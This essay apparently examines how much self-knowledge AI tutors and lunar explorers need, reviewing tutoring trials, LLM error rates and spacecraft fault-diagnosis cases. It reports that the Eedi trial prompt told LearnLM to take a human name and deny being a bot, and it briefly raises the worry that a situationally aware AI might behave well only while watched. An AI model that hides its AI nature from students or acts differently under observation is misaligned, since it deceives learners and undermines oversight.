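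A team led by the economist Michael Kremer ran another randomised trial in Andhra Pradesh between 2023 and 2025. The Indian magazine EducationWorld reports that the trial covered 14,000 students in 120 schools and that those who used an adaptive program learned about 2.3 times as much as those who did not.

These results refute the claim that a tutor cannot do its job without explicit self-awareness. They are not evidence against the weaker claim that self-awareness would help it teach better, because the researchers compared tutors with classroom teaching or with other programs. Testing that claim would require comparing two versions of one tutor that differ only in their self-knowledge.

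Koedinger and colleagues compared two versions of one tutor, but they were trying to improve the students' self-knowledge, not the tutor's. In research on tutoring, "metacognition" usually refers to students thinking about their own thinking. One version of the Geometry Cognitive Tutor asked students to name the theorem behind each step, and the other did not. The students who had to explain their steps had time for only half as many problems. They still did as well on ordinary problems in the final test, and they were better at giving reasons and at recognising when a problem lacked enough information to solve it. The tutor had prepared answers for these explanations and did not have to explain anything about itself.

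### Why widely used tutors stayed simple

Early researchers hoped for tutors that would understand students as well as a good teacher does and learn from experience how to teach. Baker observed in 2016 that the tutors with the most users were in some ways the furthest from this goal. ASSISTments offered prepared hints, explained common errors, applied its three-in-a-row rule and let teachers see the results the next morning. Few tutors of any kind used experience to improve their own teaching.

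Baker suggests several reasons. Automatic responses to students' behaviour take a lot of work to write. His own response to gaming took several months to build and worked in only a few lessons. Such responses are also brittle, because a program can't easily detect that its model of a student is clearly wrong or that its attempt to help is failing, and it is poorly equipped to respond if the student starts crying. Students' attitudes also change over time, so somebody has to keep checking that the old responses still work.

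Most of these are failures of self-monitoring, and Baker accepts that a tutor could conceivably recognise when its help was failing. But he proposes that programs collect and summarise the data and people decide what to do. In one of his examples, a geometry tutor treated all problems about the area of a circle as exercises in one skill. Researchers analysed students' answers and found that some of the problems required reasoning backwards, which was a separate skill. After they redesigned the lesson, students learned significantly faster. People had corrected the tutor's description of its subject without the tutor having to detect the error.

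The Rajasthan trial also suggests that a tutoring program's results can depend heavily on having an adult in the room. In the third year, the schools had to share computer-room assistants, with one for every three or four schools. Students spent less time on Mindspark and their gains were smaller, although the relation between time and learning stayed the same.

However, the success of simple tutors does not prove that designers have tried more elaborate features and found them useless. Baker notes that some of these features improved learning in small studies, even in tutors already in wide use, but developers still did not add them to the versions most students received. He also thinks good ideas may simply be slow to get from laboratories into classrooms.

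He gives one example of a mistake that a tutor makes about its own influence. Bayesian knowledge tracing's estimates can predict students' scores on a later test, but not if the tutor uses them to decide how much practice each student gets. A likely reason is that the tutor keeps every student practising until the estimates are all about equally high, so they no longer distinguish one student from another. A teacher who used them to choose students for extra help before an exam would be relying on differences that the tutor had removed.

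## What a tutor built on a language model needs to know about itself

A tutor built on a language model writes its explanations while the student waits, so nobody can check them in advance. Writing them on the spot saves designers a lot of work. Asher, Cao and Carvalho point out in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) that developers of earlier tutors had to anticipate every mistake a student might make and write the feedback for it beforehand.

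A language-model tutor can be wrong in ways that no author has seen, so its designer can't assume, as with a conventional tutor, that a student who disputes a mark is mistaken.

### How often language-model tutors are wrong

A tutor can solve a problem correctly and still teach it badly. One problem from Asher and colleagues has a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. The right equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. A student who types 2x + 2y + 10 = 500 may think that the gate requires extra fencing, or may have typed the wrong sign. The tutor can't learn which from solving the problem, and explaining the wrong mistake could confuse the student. A model's score on a mathematics test is therefore a poor guide to how often it will make errors as a tutor.

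Early language models made many mistakes in mathematics. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, asked GPT-4 to solve 57 practice problems from a Turkish high school ten times each, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, had an older model write worked solutions to algebra and statistics problems, and found 32 per cent were wrong. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

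Two later papers count errors in feedback to real students. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 feedback messages that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students after a mock statistics exam in Munich. The researchers counted anything that might mislead or confuse a beginner as an error. About 7 per cent of the messages contained errors, although the model had the correct solutions. The exam was in January 2024, so the model was already old when the paper was published.

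The most recent figure is far lower, at five factual errors in 3,617 draft messages. It comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, in which the LearnLM team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested a model called LearnLM in British schools. Human tutors reviewed each draft before a student could see it, and a later audit found the five errors. In one, a student had chosen "impossible" for a question about probability, and LearnLM's draft treated the answer as "certain". The team describes the audit as a review of the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten, so it could have missed errors in the drafts they approved.

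| Source | Model | Did the model have the correct answer? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | 49% of answers |
| Pardos and Bhandari | ChatGPT 3.5 | No | 32% of worked solutions |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | About 7% of feedback messages |
| The LearnLM team | LearnLM, from Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 0.1% of draft messages |

We can't attribute the whole decline to the prepared answers, because the models, tasks and definitions of an error also differ. None of the rows covers a current model that tutors without prepared answers, the case a designer would most like to have figures for.

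The error rate matters most when a student objects. Suppose she is right 70 per cent of the time, the tutor is wrong with probability e, and the two of them disagree about an answer. If exactly one of them is right, and the tutor is no more likely to go wrong on the problems she finds hard, the chance that the tutor is the one at fault is

0.7e / (0.7e + 0.3(1 − e))

If the tutor is wrong 49 per cent of the time, this probability is 69 per cent, and the tutor should usually give way. With an error rate of 7 per cent, the probability falls to 15 per cent, so the tutor should at least check its answer again. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability is well under 1 per cent, and the tutor can go on explaining.

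A designer who knows the error rate can choose one of these policies herself. But, as with the tutor that misread typed formulas, a single policy works badly if the rate varies. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4 almost always solved some of their problems and almost never solved others, so a tutor built on it would benefit from estimating how likely it is to be wrong on each question.

### Why the student may not notice

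A student comes to a tutor because she doesn't know the subject, so she is a poor judge of the tutor's answers. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) warns that learners may also treat fluent writing as a sign that an answer is correct. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which cites earlier research, telling a student that her wrong answer is right is especially harmful because she is less likely to notice the tutor's mistake. If the tutor rejects a right answer, she may at least check her work again.

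Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school classes an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, which they called GPT Base, to use while practising for an exam. Their estimates imply that access to GPT-4 raised a student's practice score by about 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a problem it always solved, and lowered the score by about 0.09 on a problem where its reasoning was always wrong. Mistakes in arithmetic lowered scores about as much as mistakes in reasoning, although high-school students should be able to catch them. The researchers inferred that students were simply copying.

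The errors apparently did little lasting harm, however. On a later exam without help, these students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised with only their books and notes, but they did no worse on the problems that corresponded to GPT-4's reasoning mistakes than on the others. They had learned less from the practice and were not aware of it. The more likely cause is that GPT-4 gave them answers, which would have reduced their learning even if every answer had been right.

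A tutor that knew exactly how reliable it was could still teach badly by doing its students' work for them. A rule about when to give answers would fix this.

### Prepared solutions

The simplest way to prevent wrong answers is to give the model the correct ones. In a second version of the program, GPT Tutor, Bastani and colleagues added teachers' solutions and common student mistakes to the prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation. For one problem about parallel lines, they included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and warned that some students would take the slope of the original line to be 2 instead of 2/3. They also instructed the model to give hints and never the full solution.

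Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute sessions. During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the GPT Tutor students did about as well as those without AI, so the harm had disappeared but there was no benefit. We cannot tell from the experiment how much the solutions contributed, because the researchers introduced them together with the rule against giving answers away.

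This remedy requires no self-knowledge. The tutor compares the student's work with the teacher's solution and doesn't need to consider whether it could have solved the problem itself. The designer, rather than the tutor, knows that the model is unreliable and has already accounted for it.

A Harvard physics course had better results with a similar design. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor used at home with a class in which students solved problems together and received feedback. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. According to Liang's summary, also titled *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, the 194 students learned over twice as much with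 the tutor, in less time. The trial covered only two lessons, and it compared the tutor with a class, so it does not show how the tutor would have done without the notes.

Asher and colleagues held the prepared material constant and varied how the tutor used it. They recruited 400 American adults who had failed to write an equation for a fencing problem, and gave them three more to practise on. After each attempt, a participant received one of four kinds of feedback:

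- the correct equation
- the equation with a standard explanation
- the standard explanation with a few sentences from a language model about the participant's own error
- a conversation in which the model asked questions until the participant found the answer

The model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, and for the conversations it had the correct equation and the standard explanation. Ordinary software marked the pretest equations by checking whether they described the right line, so it could accept any equivalent form without using the model.

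On test questions like those they had practised, participants who had conversations scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who read explanations. They resolved 64 per cent of their errors in conversation, though their sessions took nearly twice as long. Personal explanations did no better than standard ones. The researchers had predicted that the conversations would not be worth the time, which makes the result more credible.

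The tutor helped here by responding to the student's error and continuing until she had corrected it, which requires information about the student. Asher and colleagues contrast this tutor with Khanmigo, which normally waits for a student to ask for help. In a two-year trial in 18 American middle schools, students used Khanmigo in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made errors, and it raised their test scores by just 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Giving Khanmigo more self-knowledge would not have helped the students who never wrote to it.

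Prepared solutions have limits. Herklotz and colleagues' 7 per cent shows that a model can have the right solution and still explain it wrongly. The LearnLM team expects that its results depend partly on mathematics questions having precise answers, and says the results are only limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature. The designer may also have prepared nothing for an unexpected question, such as when a student who is balancing an equation asks why salt melts ice.

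### Asking the same question ten times

A tutor can compare several of its own answers to such questions. Pardos and Bhandari asked ChatGPT for ten solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. The error rate fell to between 0 and 2 per cent in three algebra courses and to 13 per cent in statistics.

The method works when a model's mistakes vary. Suppose a tutor is right 70 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. The chance that at least two of three attempts are right is

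0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78

If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 35 per cent, so voting makes it worse. It would do better if its wrong answers differed, because they would split the vote. Voting therefore helps least on problems that a model consistently misunderstands. It also works only for answers that a program can compare, and two equally good hints about the slope of a line may have no words in common.

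Taking the most common answer involves a little self-monitoring. But a program that throws away the count treats a vote of four to three the same as a vote of ten to nothing. If it keeps the count, it has an estimate of its reliability on that question, which it can use to decide whether to answer or fetch a teacher.

A tutor can sometimes do better by checking its answer against something outside the model. If a chemistry tutor balances the burning of propane as C₃H₈ + 5O₂ → 3CO₂ + 4H₂O, a short conventional program can confirm that each side has three carbon atoms, eight hydrogen atoms and ten oxygen atoms. This count would catch a wrongly balanced equation even if the model gave the same one ten times, whereas a vote among those ten answers would accept it.

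Pardos and Bhandari also tested whether the solutions helped people learn. They assigned 274 online participants to ChatGPT's solutions, hints by human tutors, or no hints. The average score rose by 17 percentage points with ChatGPT, 12 with the human hints and 2 with neither. The difference between ChatGPT and the human hints was not statistically significant. The experiment did not test voting. It also did not test what happens when students see wrong solutions, because one of the researchers had checked ChatGPT's solutions by hand and removed the problems it got wrong.

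### A teacher who reads every message

Eedi, a British company that runs an online mathematics platform, relied on teachers rather than the model to judge the model's messages. In its trial with Google from May to June 2025, a qualified teacher read each message that LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools, and 17 tutors.

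When students answered the first question of a unit wrongly, the platform gave some of them a hint that people had written for their mistake. It gave the others a chat, either with a human tutor alone or with LearnLM under supervision. LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, the misconception behind it and the correct explanation.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second attempt | Right on the first question of the next topic |
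|---|---|---|
| Prepared hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were much better than a prepared hint at helping students correct a mistake. On the next topic, LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a deficit of 1.4 points to a lead of 12.4. LearnLM worked with a teacher, so these results do not show how it would have done alone.

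The supervisors sent 74.4 per cent of the drafts unchanged. They intervened mostly for reasons other than accuracy. In 44 per cent of their edits they changed the pace of the conversation, usually because LearnLM was still asking questions after the student had found the answer. One tutor described children who had lost patience and wanted to go. In another 20 per cent they changed the tone, and some of the smallest edits removed an emoji.

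A tutor that could estimate when its facts were doubtful could save a teacher's time by sending only those messages for review. If the supervisors had been looking only for the five known errors, they would have read more than 700 drafts for each one, so even a rough estimate of doubt might have saved most of the work. But it would not have identified the drafts that were correct but annoying. To catch those, LearnLM would have needed to detect when its own questions were frustrating the student, for example by counting how many it had asked since the student got the answer right.

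Reviewing every message also requires a teacher to be present. In the trial, 82 per cent of supervisors chose being able to help several students at once as the most useful feature, but the trial was not designed to measure how many students each supervisor could handle.

### Admitting doubt

A tutor that estimates its own reliability could tell the student when it is unsure, or hand her over to a teacher. This would plausibly help, but no published trial seems to have randomly assigned students to a tutor that does this and measured the effect on both learning and trust. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, which describes an AI mentor with rules for when to involve a person, leaves the long-term effect of human oversight to future research.

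Marking doubtful messages could help or harm the student. Suppose a tutor sends 100 messages and 7 are wrong. A permanent notice that it can make mistakes gives the student no reason to doubt one message more than another, so she would check all 100 or, more likely, none. If the tutor instead marks 20 messages as doubtful and these include 5 of the errors, she can find those 5 by checking only 20 messages. But the other 15 marked messages are correct, so she might learn to distrust good advice. She might also become less careful with the 80 unmarked messages, 2 of which are wrong.

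Pardos and Bhandari suggest that designers present the tutor as an "imperfect robot" when they cannot bring its errors close to zero, so that students consider its answers critically, but the suggestion was not tested. This approach may not suit young children. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* argues that primary pupils are probably less able than older users to evaluate a chatbot's output, because their awareness of their own thinking is still developing. It may be safer for the tutor to call the teacher without asking these pupils to judge its answers.

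A proper trial would give every student the same model and vary only whether the tutor acted on its uncertainty estimates. The trial would have to record both how often students rejected correct advice and how often they accepted errors.

### What the tutor tells students about itself

The prompt in the Eedi trial contained very little about the tutor, and some of it was false. It gave LearnLM a human name, such as Claire, and included an instruction not to let students know it was a bot. One sample reply to rude students was a reminder that they were speaking to a real person. This was partly true because a teacher approved each message. The researchers had also told students beforehand that their tutors might use AI. But the reply would be a lie if the company removed the teacher and kept the prompt.

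In the European Union, the AI Act now requires providers to ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system are told it is an AI, unless that is obvious. In the United States, the rules depend on the state. Utah, for example, requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it to anyone who clearly asks. Maine requires a notice if a business's chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Both laws are about consumers, so it is less clear how they apply when a public school provides the tutor.

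A label on the screen could meet the European duty without any self-knowledge in the tutor. The Utah rule is more demanding because it applies when somebody asks whether the tutor is human. A language model has learned from text by people, who describe themselves as people, so the designer has to make sure that it answers truthfully. One sentence in the prompt may be enough, though the designer should test whether the tutor still gives the right answer after a long conversation.

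The AI Act also classes many systems that evaluate students' learning as high-risk, including those that use the results to decide what a student should learn next. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, the provider will have to tell schools how accurate the system is and what its limitations are. The provider can do this in a manual, so the tutor itself doesn't need to contain the information.

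A student may still ask the tutor what it can help with. GPT Tutor was told to discuss only the current problem, and it could follow that instruction without being able to list the subjects it taught well. A tutor that takes any question needs a more detailed description of its abilities, including what it can perceive. Pardos and Bhandari had to leave out problems with figures because their model could read only text. If a student asks a text-only tutor about the triangle in her textbook, it should tell her that it cannot see the triangle, since it may otherwise invent one.

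Memory causes a similar difficulty. LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, and one supervisor regretted that it could not greet a student it had already helped twice. A tutor can omit a warm greeting, but it must still answer accurately. If the student says, "Do it the way you showed me last week," a tutor with no record of last week should ask her to describe the method. It must represent that its records cover only the current session, because otherwise it could not tell a forgotten lesson from one that never took place.

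A designer can write most of these small pieces of self-knowledge into the prompt, but she has to keep them up to date. If the company adds memory or image recognition without updating the description, the tutor will tell students that it lacks these features.

### More self-knowledge than the job requires

There are two main reasons not to give a tutor as much self-knowledge as possible, even though some of it might prove useful.

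The first risk is that students may credit the tutor with a mind. A program that says it is worried about having confused a student sounds as if it has feelings, and a lonely child might believe it does. The supervisors in the Eedi trial valued personal touches because they kept students engaged, so a company has some incentive to encourage this impression. The risk depends largely on wording. "I checked this three times and got two different answers" tells the student more about the tutor's reliability than "I feel unsure," which also suggests an inner life. But a student could read a mind into the first sentence too, and labeling the tutor as AI may not prevent that.

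The second reason is safety. Some researchers worry that a system with goals of its own and detailed knowledge of its situation, such as who oversees it and whether it is being tested, might behave well only while someone is watching. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without having goals or built-in awareness of its situation. A tutor can teach mathematics without knowing who oversees it or whether it is being tested.

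A tutor's knowledge of its own limits is a safeguard. Without an estimate of its own errors, a tutor will teach a false rule as confidently as a true one and will not call in the teacher. This is compatible with Bengio's concern, which is mostly about other kinds of knowledge. His own proposal includes explicit estimates of uncertainty to reduce the danger of overconfident answers. A tutor could likewise estimate that it is often wrong about statistics without having any information about its developer's plans.

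The separation is harder to achieve in practice. A language model is trained on text about language models, so before a designer writes the prompt, it may already contain a good deal of information about how companies test and supervise them. She can't easily remove that information, but she can avoid adding facts that the tutor has no use for. Where a separate program or a teacher can check the answers just as well, she can also leave the knowledge needed for checking outside the tutor.

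## What a lunar explorer needs to know about itself

A lunar explorer that gets into difficulty can call its operators, but they are about 380,000 kilometres away and may not be able to help in time, whereas a tutoring program can often call a teacher. How much the explorer needs to know about itself depends largely on how long it takes to get help.

### How long help takes

A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return. SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* reports that the round trip to NASA's Deep Space 1 took 14 minutes when the probe was almost 330 times as far away as the Moon. For Mars, it takes between about 6 and 44 minutes. A rover moving at 5 centimetres a second travels about 12 centimetres in two and a half seconds, but 42 metres in 14 minutes.

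In the early 1970s, Soviet crews on Earth drove two Lunokhod rovers on the Moon using pictures from the rovers' cameras, and the second rover covered nearly 40 kilometres. This shows that a rover can explore the Moon without much self-knowledge, although even the Lunokhods stopped automatically if they tilted too far.

However, signal travel is often the shortest part of the wait. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, also count the time operators need to diagnose a problem and to write and check a series of commands. If this takes three hours, help reaches a lunar rover after three hours and a few seconds, and a rover with a 14-minute delay after about three and a quarter hours. The Moon's closeness therefore makes steering from Earth much easier but hardly shortens the wait when a problem is difficult to diagnose.

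An explorer has to handle a fault itself if the damage will happen before help can arrive. Both on the Moon and on Mars, it must respond on its own to a short circuit that could ruin the battery within a second. An operator can steer a lunar rover around a rock, but a Mars rover must avoid the rock on its own or stop and wait. In both places, engineers have time to deal with a slowly wearing wheel.

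Sometimes a lunar explorer has no contact with Earth at all. The far side of the Moon never faces Earth, so an explorer there depends on a relay satellite. A solar-powered machine may also have to turn off its radio during the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks. Carbone and Loparo, in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Spacecraft Electrical Power Systems*, argue that autonomous operation becomes essential when people on the ground cannot monitor and control a spacecraft. The same is true when a lunar rover loses contact behind a hill, even for just an hour.

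### A satellite that did not turn back

Some faults cut a machine off from its operators. The lost satellite that Anderson and Perlis cite was told to turn and look at something away from Earth, but not to turn back. Once it had turned, nobody could send it another command. Anderson and Perlis do not name the satellite or give a source, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

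An expectation of regular contact might have saved the explorer, and it requires very little machinery. Many spacecraft have a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft treats this as a reception fault and tries to restore contact, for example by turning its antenna towards Earth or switching to a spare receiver.

A spacecraft can recover from lost contact with even less self-knowledge. In July 2023, a mistaken command turned the antenna of Voyager 2 two degrees away from Earth. The probe was already programmed to realign itself several times a year, whether or not it had lost contact, and the next realignment was due in October. Engineers got a command through before then, in August, by using a very strong signal. A timer lets a spacecraft respond to lost contact sooner, so self-knowledge helps here but is not strictly necessary.

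### The spacecraft with a model of its parts

Remote Agent, a NASA program that flew Deep Space 1 for parts of a week in May 1999, probably had the most elaborate self-model to have controlled a spacecraft. Operators gave it goals, such as taking pictures of asteroids for navigation and running the engine for up to 12 hours. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and a program called the executive turned the schedule into commands. A third program, Livingstone, worked out the spacecraft's condition.

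Livingstone had a model of the spacecraft's parts and the states each could be in. A power switch, for example, could be on, off, tripped, stuck on, stuck off or in an unknown state. The model described behaviour in broad terms, such as whether current was flowing. It grouped causes that called for the same response, so welded contacts and a failed driver circuit both counted as a stuck switch. The unknown state let Livingstone conclude that a part had failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

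The model also included sensors as parts that could fail. This is important because a strange reading can mean that something is wrong with the spacecraft or with the sensor. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a switch that should be off although current still seems to be flowing. If the switch also has a position sensor, the diagnosis goes roughly like this:

1. The executive sends a command to turn the switch off. Livingstone registers the command and predicts an "off" position and no current.
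2. The current sensor reads 0.3 amps, which other software translates into "not zero".
3. This contradicts the prediction, so either the switch did not open or the current sensor is wrong.
4. Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of states that fits all the readings. If the position sensor reads "on", one faulty switch explains both readings, whereas blaming the sensors requires two failures. If it reads "off", one faulty current sensor is the simpler explanation.
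5. If Livingstone concludes that the switch is still on, it recommends the cheapest remedy, which is to repeat the command.
6. If repeated commands fail, the executive puts the spacecraft into a safe state and asks for a new plan that leaves the device on.

If each part independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, a particular single failure would be about a hundred times as likely as a particular pair of failures. Livingstone could therefore reach a sensible conclusion without observing the switch directly.

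It did not always need a complete diagnosis. In one test, it inferred from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed, but it could not determine which. It recommended switching to a different way of controlling the spacecraft, because that would solve the problem in either case.

Remote Agent even had a small model of its own thinking. Making a plan took 50 to 90 minutes, so the planner reserved time in each plan for making the next one.

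### What happened in flight

The test began on 17 May. Bernard and colleagues explain that the engineers could not count on anything breaking during the experiment, so they simulated faults by giving Remote Agent false readings. The program concluded that the camera's power switch had stuck on and made a new plan. Its conclusion followed from the readings, although the real switch was working.

The next morning, the engine was still running when Remote Agent should have turned it off. Two processes in the executive were waiting for each other. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that this deadlock had not happened once in thousands of opportunities on the ground. The engineers stopped the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon.

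Nicola Muscettola, a computer scientist on the team, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* that Remote Agent had provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. The team's technical reports describe a smaller contribution. Remote Agent's messages showed that it was still running and had not abandoned its plan, and the engineers used its command interface to collect more information before working out what had gone wrong.

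Livingstone could not have made this diagnosis, because its model covered switches, valves and sensors but not the executive's processes. The regular messages showing that each part of the program was "alive" did not reveal the fault either, since a program can be alive but stuck. A separate check of whether the engine had stopped on time would have revealed the problem without any knowledge of its cause.

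A second run, lasting six hours, took place that Friday. A single message about the engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, which left the program's detailed self-model out of date, with a false record of the engine's state. Bernard and colleagues note that resending such messages at regular intervals would have avoided the problem. The error was harmless, and the two runs together achieved all the experiment's formal objectives.

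Deep Space 1 had already flown for about seven months with ordinary software, so it did not need Remote Agent's rich self-model to stay in space. Its ordinary fault protection was also ready to shut Remote Agent down if Remote Agent took too long to solve a problem. The experiment showed that a spacecraft can use a rich self-model to continue its work after a fault, but it did not compare how much work the spacecraft did with and without one.

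Remote Agent also fell short of explicit self-awareness. The planner, the executive and Livingstone each had its own models, so knowledge about the camera, for instance, was divided among three programs. Software on Earth produced Remote Agent's plain-English reports to the public. The team had designed that software for the expected course of events, and the reports did not describe the bugs accurately.

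*Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, by people who had helped fly Livingstone, reports that no spacecraft project later adopted it in operations. One difficulty was testing. In the last months before the flight, the team rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes to Remote Agent, often because avoiding the situation that triggered a bug seemed safer than changing code they had already tested. The planning methods had more success. According to NASA's *Autonomous Systems and Robotics* (2004), technology derived from Remote Agent helped people on Earth plan the daily work of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

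### A lander that rejected a correct reading

On 26 April 2023, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace approached the Moon. According to ispace (2023), the altitude reading from its sensors rose sharply as it passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high. This reading differed so much from the software's own estimate that the software classified the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on.

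The lander slowed to less than a metre a second, as planned, and calculated that it had reached the ground, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. At that speed, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the surface. It kept descending until it ran out of fuel, and then presumably fell.

This is the company's own analysis of its flight data. Moon Monday, a newsletter about lunar exploration, gives the same explanation and says that the laser rangefinder's reading was correct. It isn't an independent check, because it relies on ispace's briefing. The cliff also accounts for only about 3 of the 5 kilometres. A likely reason for the rest is that the estimate drifted once the sensor could no longer correct it, although ispace did not explain this in its announcement.

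The lander's software wrongly classified its own working altitude sensor as faulty and rejected the correct readings. McCarthy's robot would make the opposite error by relying on a broken battery sensor. Without the sensor check, the lander would have used the correct altitude and might well have landed, so in this case self-monitoring was worse than none.

The engineers sensibly included the check to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. But they changed the landing site after a major design review in 2021, and their later simulations did not adequately represent the ground along the new route. This could change what a sudden jump in the sensor's reading meant. Suppose the sensor produces a false jump in one landing out of a thousand. Over a flat plain, a jump of 3 kilometres almost certainly means that the sensor has failed. On a route that always crosses a 3-kilometre cliff, there will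 be a jump in every landing, and it will nearly always be real. The lander therefore needed information about the Moon's terrain to judge whether its sensor was working.

The lander could also have reconsidered the sensor it had rejected. When its calculated altitude reached zero but its legs had not touched the ground, part of its model of the situation had to be wrong. A lander with a metacognitive loop might have treated this as a violation of its expectations and tried the sensor again, though this check is easy to think of in hindsight.

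### A lander that accepted an impossible one

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander failed in nearly the opposite way at Mars in October 2016. An instrument that measured its rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, longer than the engineers had expected. The software kept using the reading, misjudged which way the lander was facing and calculated that the lander was below the ground when it was still about 3.7 kilometres up. The software then released the parachute, fired the braking engines briefly and turned on equipment meant for use after landing.

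The agency's inquiry recommended several simple checks, including that an altitude cannot be negative and that it cannot drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. Either could have exposed the error in the software's calculation, but the second is uncomfortably similar to the check that led to the error in ispace's lander.

The safest checks are for things that cannot happen on any route. A lander under a parachute is never underground, but its distance to the ground can change by kilometres in a moment if it passes over a cliff. A check based on what usually happens is still useful, as long as the machine treats a failed check as a reason to look for more evidence and not as proof that a sensor is broken.

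Detecting a bad sensor is also of limited use without an alternative. Science Japan (2025) reports that in June 2025, ispace's second lander was descending too fast when its data stopped at an altitude of 192 metres. An altitude sensor may have malfunctioned. If so, the lander needed to know that the sensor had failed and to have another way to measure its altitude.

Japan's SLIM lander lost most of the thrust from one of its two main engines about 50 metres above the Moon in January 2024. Its software detected the problem and continued the descent on the other engine. Nobody on Earth could have diagnosed the fault in the seconds available. SLIM ended up on its nose, but it survived and sent back pictures.

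### What recent explorers do for themselves

A rover on the ground can usually stop while it or its operators work out what to do next. Even so, it can lose weeks if it does not track what it is doing. In 2005, Opportunity's wheels turned far enough to carry it about 50 metres while it dug itself into a Martian dune, and its operators needed more than five weeks to free it.

Rovers can now detect wheel slip by comparing pictures they take along the way. If the wheels have turned far enough to travel 10 metres but the pictures show that the rover has moved only 4, it has lost 60 per cent of its motion to slip. It can stop when the slip exceeds a limit its operators have set, without knowing whether sand or a broken wheel is responsible.

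Small errors in these measurements add up, so on a long drive NASA's Perseverance could be more than 30 metres from where its software placed it. It might then stop early because it could not rule out a nearby hazard. Since February 2026, it has been able to find its position to within about 25 centimetres by comparing a panorama of its surroundings with a map made from orbit. Before that, it could still do its job, but it had to wait for people on Earth to make the comparison and send the answer.

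Lunar explorers may one day be able to find their position without a map. Blue Ghost, an American lander that touched down on the Moon in March 2025, carried an experimental receiver that worked out its position from the faint signals of navigation satellites around Earth.

Energy is another reason for a rover to monitor itself. Curiosity has been on Mars since 2012, and its power source gets weaker every year. Its operators allow extra time for each day's tasks in case of delays, and in 2025 they let the rover go to sleep early if it finished ahead of schedule. This saves energy for the next day, and the rover only has to keep track of which tasks it has completed.

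The three small rovers of NASA's CADRE project, designed to explore the Moon as a team, need to compare themselves with each other. They are meant to rest regularly to cool down and recharge, share reports on their condition, and choose the fittest as leader. Each rover has to know which report is its own, or all three might wait for another to lead.

Perseverance can also choose a path around rocks on its own. But when NASA used a language model to plan two of its drives in December 2025, the language model ran on Earth, and engineers tested its commands on a detailed virtual copy of the rover before sending them. The most complete model of Perseverance is therefore probably in California, where it uses none of the rover's power and people can correct it.

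### Which of these abilities a lunar explorer needs

The answer depends on the explorer's task and on whether someone can do the work from Earth:

| Ability | On the Moon | General reasoning required? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating its own height and speed while landing | The job is impossible without it | No |
| Protecting itself from fast faults, or when out of contact | Impossible on a mission where such faults are likely; otherwise worse | No |
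| Judging whether its sensors work | Worse without it, but a false judgement can be fatal | No |
| Detecting slip | Worse without it, since operators may notice too late | No |
| Finding its position on the surface | Worse without it, since operators can do it more slowly | No |
| Budgeting energy | Impossible through a long silence without at least a limit or timer; otherwise worse | No |
| Making a new plan after a fault | Usually worse without it | Some, if nobody has prepared the new plan |
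| Reporting its condition | Operators require it | No |

A lander must estimate its height and speed because its engines have to fire at the right moments, and the signal delay prevents a pilot on Earth from timing them. The entry about landing does not mean that a lander needs much of a self-model, and the theorems on control add no further requirement.

Replanning is the only ability in the table that led engineers to put anything like general reasoning on a spacecraft. Remote Agent's methods could work on another spacecraft if given a different model, and it could combine facts about the engine, the camera and the available power into a plan that nobody had written. But it could reason only about the parts and activities in its models, and its designers had to work hard to make sure it found a plan in time.

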